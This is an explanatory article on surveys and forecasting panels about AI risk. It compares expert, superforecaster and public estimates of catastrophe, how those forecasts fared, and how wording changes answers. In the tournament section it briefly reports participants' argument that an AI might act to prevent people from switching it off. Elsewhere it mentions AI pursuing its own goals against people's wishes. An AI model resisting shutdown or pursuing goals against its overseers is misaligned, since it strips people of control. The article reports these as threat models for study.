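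Companies' secrecy may make progress harder for outsiders to foresee. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI systems that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release such systems to the public. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of 25 expected more internal use.) Those who expected internal use argued that a company gains little by selling competitors a tool that helps them catch up, and that computers serving customers can't be used for research. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies that need to raise billions of dollars a year have to show investors growing revenue. One researcher at a nonprofit called secret use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

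#### Where companies and universities split

Participants at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Field and colleagues also had a category for people who mainly thought the path depended on "unknown unknowns", but despite the disagreement among participants, nobody was placed in it. They used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts, and a human reader might have placed a few people differently.

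Company researchers and academics each had explanations for why the other group was wrong. One company scientist said that people inside the labs had watched one skeptical argument after another turn out to be false. Academics said that companies have investors to impress, and that their own field has a long history of broken promises. Social pressure may also affect what researchers say. People at the companies said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If these pressures do influence answers, surveys of university researchers may understate how many take the idea seriously, and interviews at AI companies may overstate it.

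Anthropic's figures for 2026, given earlier, support what the company researchers say about AI carrying out research, but they don't show whether AI can also come up with the ideas.

Unpredictability affected the policies that participants preferred. They were divided when asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crosses them. One company scientist expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without doing any harm. Another participant feared that governments would set limits too early, blocking useful work, or too late to help. Several preferred to make companies report their progress, so that governments could decide what to do as events unfolded. This approach wouldn't depend on accurate forecasts of AI, but someone would still have to read the reports and act in time.

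### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see between rounds how the others answered and why. The researchers conducted it for the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Seventy-nine percent completed all three.

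Most of these people were specialists in AI risk, and many were not AI researchers in the usual sense. According to MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included policymakers, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and AI risk managers at financial firms. Only nine said they worked at a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers.

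The team divided the dangers of AI into 24 kinds, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Between rounds of the survey, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments. After reading the comments, one expert decided that cutting corners on safety could lead to quite severe disasters and changed their scores for competition between AI developers.

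These five risks had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

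"Dangerous capabilities" are skills, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" are races in which developers release unsafe systems to win. The averages are so close that the order within the top five means very little. The five did not include AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, the danger that Stuart Russell and many other prominent researchers stress. The experts still gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed.

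People's overreliance on AI ranked near the bottom of the list, in 20th place. The experts also gave low ratings to AI welfare, meaning harm to the AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding much from the welfare ratings, because their scale didn't cover such harm and several experts didn't know how to answer.

#### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with pragmatic efforts, the figure was at least 5 percent for all 24. The bar for a catastrophe was far lower than in AI Impacts' survey, so these numbers look much more alarming. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable social harm such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech notes that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts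 had to use the most severe level that applied.

The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. One expert thought it would be a struggle to keep the annual cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, discrimination would reach the threshold for catastrophe in five years, even if nobody died. The low threshold may also explain why environmental harm had a 12 percent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, since experts could more easily imagine $100 billion in damage by 2030 than data centers devastating a continent.

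The two universities summarized the results differently. The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) gives a single figure, "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers, who never asked for an overall probability, advise against combining the separate risks into one number.

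The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so the averages imply at least 21.5 percent, about twice Queensland's figure. The panel's answers are compatible with almost any figure above that, because the risks aren't independent. An AI that helps someone design a bioweapon, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and had a 10 percent chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Even the 21.5 percent minimum combines answers from different people, because each expert rated only some of the risks.

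Saeri and colleagues report that, after three rounds of discussion, the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for dangers without historical precedent, such as AI with its own goals. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the team, described the study to Burnham as a list of what experts think deserves attention now, not a claim that these things would definitely happen.

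In their comments, experts gave unpredictability as a reason for fearing the 24 risks, although it was not on the list itself. One expert wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers build larger systems, which makes them "difficult to predict and control". Another worried that many AI systems acting at once could produce results that nobody intended or could foresee. An expert with these worries would have given a high score to dangerous capabilities or to "multi-agent risks", and the rankings would not show that unpredictability was the reason.

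### Concern and probability in the same people

The Delphi study also shows that worries and probabilities can diverge. All 272 experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and large-scale disinformation (22.1 percent). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th by severity. Some of this difference may arise because only self-described specialists rated each risk's severity.

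One expert's explanation suggests that worry depends on more than probability. This person deliberately left out some highly probable risks, such as breaches of privacy, because they expected laws and better technology to deal with them. They chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed, weakens people's judgment, and would be very hard to undo. A probability estimate doesn't capture such considerations, so two researchers can agree that a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry about it to very different degrees if only one of them thinks somebody competent is working on it.

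A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs to know how likely it is. The UCL answers don't show whether the 96.6 percent who named something other than existential risk considered extinction impossible or gave it a 20 percent chance. If AI Impacts' median of 5 percent is roughly right, prevention is worth a great deal of money, even if hardly anyone worries much about extinction.

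Researchers' own words are a better guide to whether unpredictability is their main worry, but the answer depends on what counts as a worry. Few researchers name unpredictability when they can name only one thing, but in 40-minute interviews many say they fear that AI will exceed people's understanding, and they give this as a reason for worrying about something else. A coder who reads "I'm afraid of misuse, because we have no idea what these systems will be able to do" has to decide whether to count it as a worry about misuse, unpredictability or both.

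## Forecasting panels and how their forecasts turned out

Interviewers can learn why researchers worry, but later events rarely prove an interviewee right or wrong. Organizers of forecasting panels try to write questions that later events will settle. They define in advance what counts as a yes, and they question the same people again over months or years to see who changes their mind. Participants explain their answers in writing and can earn more if their forecasts are accurate.

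The payments follow a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by saying what they believe. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by the square of its error. Someone who believes an event has a 30 percent chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 10 percent to seem level-headed, or 50 percent to warn others, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. AI Impacts, by contrast, paid its respondents the same whatever they answered.

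### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting contest sponsored by US intelligence. Participants worked in teams, and the institute offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

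A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from AI. Catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| | AI experts (about 30) | Superforecasters (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
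| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts rated extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Their estimate of 3 percent is still below the medians of 5 to 10 percent in AI Impacts' extinction questions, which also covered humans permanently losing power.

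The superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk from AI but still thought it deserved attention. They considered a nuclear catastrophe this century almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Yet when the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, each gave AI the largest share. They may have thought too few people were already working to reduce the risk from AI.

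The tournament was also meant to test whether the two sides could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This need not reflect bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins with superhuman AI has no reason to expect anything unusual before it exists. The same participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain without bias.

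In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format, which they described as slow written exchanges between mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details of the question. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

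Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high. The rest of the dispute is about what such an AI would do. Skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and others would fight back. Worried participants replied that an AI might want to prevent people from switching it off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

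In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another panel, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about the distant future. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a 3 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12 percent for AI experts overall. That may be a reason to trust the lower figure, but this top fifth contained only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts at the task, but mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing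 forecasts with one another. Their better scores therefore don't show that they are better at forecasting what AI will do.

### A panel that reports every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. The participants were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people who worked in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy, so "expert" has a broader meaning here than in AI Impacts' surveys. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year plus prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

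For many questions, participants give a range as well as a single number. The ranges let the researchers separate people's doubts about their own forecasts from their disagreements with one another, which AI Impacts' pooled forecasts don't allow. The total variance of the pooled forecast equals the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between their central estimates. Across all the questions that allowed a range, 49 percent of the variation came from within individual forecasts and 51 percent from disagreement. If each expert had been confident and they had only disagreed with one another, the first share would have been close to zero.

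That is good evidence that experts find the effects of AI hard to foresee, at least for measurable things such as electricity use and the share of working hours in which people use AI. The experts also disagreed widely. One saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". On average, they gave that scenario a 23 percent chance of being the best description of AI in 2030, although critics have disputed the question's wording.

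### The ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One question was about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the median member of the public at 35 percent.

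Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a disaster of this size, though in 2022 they had been much more optimistic about the very largest ones, so they don't seem to be optimists by temperament. A cyberattack or a software error in a power grid, two of the causes participants mentioned most, could kill 50 people even if no machine had harm as a goal. Killing 800 million would take an unprecedented chain of events, and people who forecast from past frequencies will give it a low probability.

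Experts and superforecasters both said that if such an event happened, there was a 50 percent chance it would come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance it would come by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62 percent, these figures imply roughly a 30 percent chance of a major harm event by 2035 and 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi panel was more pessimistic, giving dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Part of the difference may be that its members could count damage that accumulates over years, while LEAP asked about an event.

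The institute also asked participants to forecast a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, assuming a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is little more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts' median forecasts follow.

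| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the estimated risk about twelvefold before 2030 and fivefold in the longer run. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

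These answers connect the unpredictable pace of AI to the fear of catastrophe more directly than anything in the one-off surveys. Suppose an expert accepts both figures for 2100, 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress, and applies the 2 percent figure to anything short of rapid progress. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, their overall estimate is 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, or about 4 percent. If they become certain of rapid progress, their estimate rises to 10 percent, although they have learned nothing new about how dangerous a powerful AI would be.

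Experts' forecasts of less deadly harms also depended on the speed of AI progress. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, experts saw a roughly one-in-four chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released.

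### Forecasts of AI progress and what happened

Forecasts about mathematics are the easiest to check, because mathematicians and computers can verify a proof.

| Forecast | When people made it | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 (tournament) | 8.6% (experts) or 2.3% (superforecasters) for the actual outcome | July 2025 |
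| AI can prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2023 (AI Impacts) | Even chance by 2045 | By September 2026 |
| AI can solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | 2023 (AI Impacts) | Even chance by 2050 | By September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | August and September 2025 (LEAP) | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

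The middle two forecasts come from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading company could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The true dates may therefore be even earlier than the table shows.

LEAP's forecast is the most striking because it was so recent. Its participants had already seen the Olympiad result when they answered, and OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes solution only about a year later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several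 checking programs.

According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many participants who gave low forecasts pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. They thought this made the dates of 2027 and 2030 almost impossible to meet however good AI became. Their forecasts therefore partly reflected the waiting period, and some of them may have expected a solution sooner than their answers imply.

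But others gave mathematical reasons, which now look weak. They noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that the rest needed creativity that current AI lacked or a new kind of system. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Participants with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said that January that Google DeepMind and its partners were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was nearly right, except that OpenAI solved one first. His forecast was a better guide than the institute president's, even though his company had products to sell.

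An event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise proves little. But language models also did far better than the tournament's forecasters expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual results on these three tests and the Olympiad an average probability of 9.7 percent, while AI experts had given them 24.6 percent. The same improvements in language models led to all four surprises, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

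The same participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in both cases. Their caution about new technology improved their hydrogen forecasts, although it made their AI forecasts less accurate.

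### Forecasts for a single year

People forecast much better when they look only a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The participants had joined through a newsletter and social media, and most were fairly new to the field. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would turn out extremely badly.

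| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
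| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while they were still answering. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among those who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered after it. LEAP's experts, who were forecasting further ahead, may have been too cautious about the same test. In the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19 percent, their median forecast for 2030 was 75 percent. By the end of the year, the best score had risen more than a third of the way from 19 to 75 percent.

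The forecasters predicted AI's test scores better than its effects on the world. They were about as bullish on AI as anyone, yet their forecast of the companies' revenue was only half the actual figure. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They also seem to have been overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the right answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58 percent did.

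Test scores follow trends that anyone can extend for another twelve months. In the 2022 tournament, a simple program that extended current trends did better than the typical participant. Trends help much less in forecasting when AI will do something for the first time, or what people will do with it afterward.

### From missed capabilities to catastrophe

The tournament's results don't show that people who underestimated AI also underestimated its dangers. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later.

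An estimate of the risk of catastrophe combines a judgment of how soon very capable AI will arrive with a judgment of how likely it is to be disastrous once it does. The errors about mathematics bear on the first judgment. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner should probably raise their estimate of extinction, and the 2022 answers suggest an increase from about 0.2 percent to about 1 percent. But whether 1 percent is too low, or 6 percent too high, depends on the second judgment, which AI's progress in mathematics cannot settle. Someone who underestimated the speed of progress and overestimated its danger could even have reached the right number by accident.

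In 2022 the AI experts gave a catastrophe a 0.35 percent chance by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01 percent. Both groups thought a catastrophe by now was very unlikely, so the absence of one is little evidence for either forecast. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage may be more useful, because the forecasters who answered it expect to learn the answer during their careers.

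## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two groups that give different estimates of AI risk may disagree about AI, or they may have answered different questions. A survey team can tell which by splitting one group at random and wording the question differently for each part. The parts should hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. AI Impacts has run comparisons like this on AI researchers since 2016.

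### Four ways to ask about extinction

At first AI Impacts asked only how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that this came to seem too vague about how bad the outcome had to be, so she added two questions explicitly about extinction. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues added a third extinction question and asked each respondent one of the three at random.

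| What respondents judged the chance of | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or a similar loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI, assuming it exists, turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

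The second row conflicts with the first. Human extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause human extinction, so it can't be more likely. Nobody answered both questions, so no single respondent made this mistake. But two random groups should have the same beliefs, so at least one of the medians differs from what researchers would say if they compared the questions. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story more probable than a general claim that includes it, perhaps because the details make the story easier to imagine.

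Grace suggested a more mundane explanation when the same thing happened in 2022: the median lies close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. Few people give an answer in between, such as 7, so if the share answering 10 or more rises from 47 to 51 percent of respondents, the median doubles from 5 to 10.

That explains why the jump is so large, but probably not why it happened. The mean, which doesn't jump between round numbers, was also 3.2 points higher when the question mentioned control. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The mean was higher with that wording in 2022 too, at 20.5 percent compared with 15.7, although only about 150 people answered each question. Mentioning control seems to have raised the average answer by about a fifth.

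For the same reason, a survey that asked about extinction caused by the unpredictability of AI might get a higher figure than one about extinction in general. Such a result would not show that unpredictability worried researchers most.

The mean for the original question, in the last row of the table, is also surprising because it is far lower than the means for the extinction questions. It should be at least as high, since the original question covers any extremely bad outcome and tells respondents to assume that someone builds HLMI. (The gap was smaller in 2022, when the original question had a mean of 14 percent.) The layout of the form may be the reason. The extinction questions had a single blank to fill in, but the original question made respondents divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so anything they gave to disaster had to come from the other four.

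The mean answer was 16.2 percent when the question had no deadline and 14.4 percent when it included "within the next 100 years", a difference small enough to be chance. Either most respondents thought that if AI ever destroyed humanity, it would do so within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The time limit may have mattered much more in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 panel. Its skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and its worried members put it at 20 percent. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI cutting the population by at least half along with a large fall in wellbeing. On that question, the skeptics said 30 percent and the worried group said 40, according to the institute's research director in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what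 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

Karger concludes that both groups are concerned about AI and mainly disagree about timing. The institute changed both the deadline and the outcome between questions, so we can't tell how much each change affected the answers, and nobody has much basis for a forecast about the year 3000. Still, depending on the question cited, a journalist could accurately report that these skeptics see a one-in-800 or a three-in-ten chance of disaster from AI.

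### Tasks, occupations and dates

The largest gap between two wordings in AI Impacts' surveys is between HLMI, which is about tasks, and the full automation of labor, which is about occupations. The pooled forecasts in 2023 gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation consists mostly of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs.

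Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting occupations first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it.

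The second difference seems more likely to matter. Just before the main question, these respondents had been thinking about the hardest job to automate that they could imagine. They most often chose work in computing and mathematics, which is roughly what they do themselves. People who forecast "every task" had no such prompt, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the most difficult one.

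The wording even affects whether researchers' forecasts for human-level machines appear to have moved earlier or later. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecast for occupations moved 28 years later.

A third method gave a date close to the one for tasks. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a researcher had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years, the rest would take another 15 years at the same speed. The median projection for reaching human level was 19 years, although each respondent was describing one area, not all of human work.

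Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for probabilities or dates. In 2023, respondents who gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years had a pooled forecast of a 50% chance within 34 years. For those who gave dates for fixed probabilities, it was 17 years. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change since 2022.

But both forms of the question show the same change between the surveys. The expected date moved 11 years earlier, from 2068 to 2057 in one and from 2051 to 2040 in the other. Grace's first figures for 2022 were 46 and 29 years, so the gap between the two forms was also 17 years then. Repeating a flawed question can measure a change well if the flaw stays the same, just as a bathroom scale that reads five pounds too high still shows whether someone has lost weight.

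Some respondents misunderstood what the numbers meant. About 200 gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 50 percent chance within 10 years and 30 percent within 20, which is impossible because the longer period includes the shorter one. Some of them seem to have divided 100 percent among the three periods. The team removed impossible answers, but could have missed someone who made the same mistake and wrote 10, 30 and 60 percent. That person would have meant 10, 40 and 100 percent, and so would have looked less confident of early HLMI than they were. This might explain some of the 17-year gap, but probably not much.

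### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect comes from members of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates recruited online about the chance of human extinction by 2100. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of known odds, including the chance that a fair coin lands tails (1 in 2), that a person dies from lightning (1 in 300,000), and that a newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

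| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | In percentages | In odds, after examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government could justify enormous spending to prevent the larger risk, but if the risk were the smaller one, it would do better to spend the money on road safety.

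The experiment can't show which part of the new question caused the drop, because the institute introduced the odds and the examples together. The institute also went back to people who had already answered in percentages instead of comparing random groups, as Karger explains in the 80,000 Hours interview. In later work it removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. If so, their answers depend on which rare events the researchers happened to list, and "1 in 30 million" is no more a considered estimate than "2 percent."

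Examples can also improve an estimate, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, the host guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, the chance is around 1 in 50,000.

He thinks the whole effect arises because people rarely deal with small probabilities in daily life and often can't tell 2 percent from one in 300,000. He mentions that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and put it at about 15 percent. Many people who work on the subject find that number frightening.

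Even when everyone answers in percentages, the public's estimates vary widely. According to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, American adults' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had a median of 15 percent and a mean of 26 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. The college graduates' median for the same event was 2 percent.

AI researchers might be subject to the same effect, but Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt that those who say 5 percent mean something tiny in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0 or 1 if they wanted to enter a whole number. Many respondents gave 10 percent or far more, and they can't all have meant one in a million. If comparing extinction with other rare events always lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about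 AI's effects should give the lowest numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

The first argument works against rounding errors but is weaker against answers like Khan's, in which a person chooses a number because it sounds low, as 5 percent does in most conversations. The second argument is better, because nobody writes 50 percent to express a remote possibility. Researchers also work with probabilities more than most people do, so the wording of a question should sway them less. But at the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Even if the effect on AI researchers were only a thousandth as strong as on the public, it would reduce a 5 percent estimate to less than 0.01 percent.

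### Questions that readers misunderstood

News reports have said that a third of AI researchers think AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which 36 percent of respondents agreed with a related statement, but the reports changed both who was surveyed and what they agreed with. The respondents were specialists in language processing, not a sample of AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues note that the survey's target population was 6,323 people and that the 36 percent who agreed were about 118 people.

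Respondents who agreed were saying only that it was "plausible" for AI decisions to cause such a catastrophe, which is much weaker than expecting one. The AI would not need to be superhuman or have goals of its own. An automated warning system that mistook a flock of birds for missiles and started a war would qualify.

The 36 percent figure may also make researchers seem less worried than they are. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome such as human extinction, which would be worse than most nuclear wars. However, the two surveys differed in their respondents and assumptions.

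News coverage has oversimplified AI Impacts' own results in similar ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the extinction questions also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which AI Impacts lists as a significant limitation. Nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest that it may be a small part. Axios conflated different outcomes in September 2026, when it reported that researchers calculate the risk of "human extinction" and then gave odds of 10 or 20 percent for "AI catastrophe".

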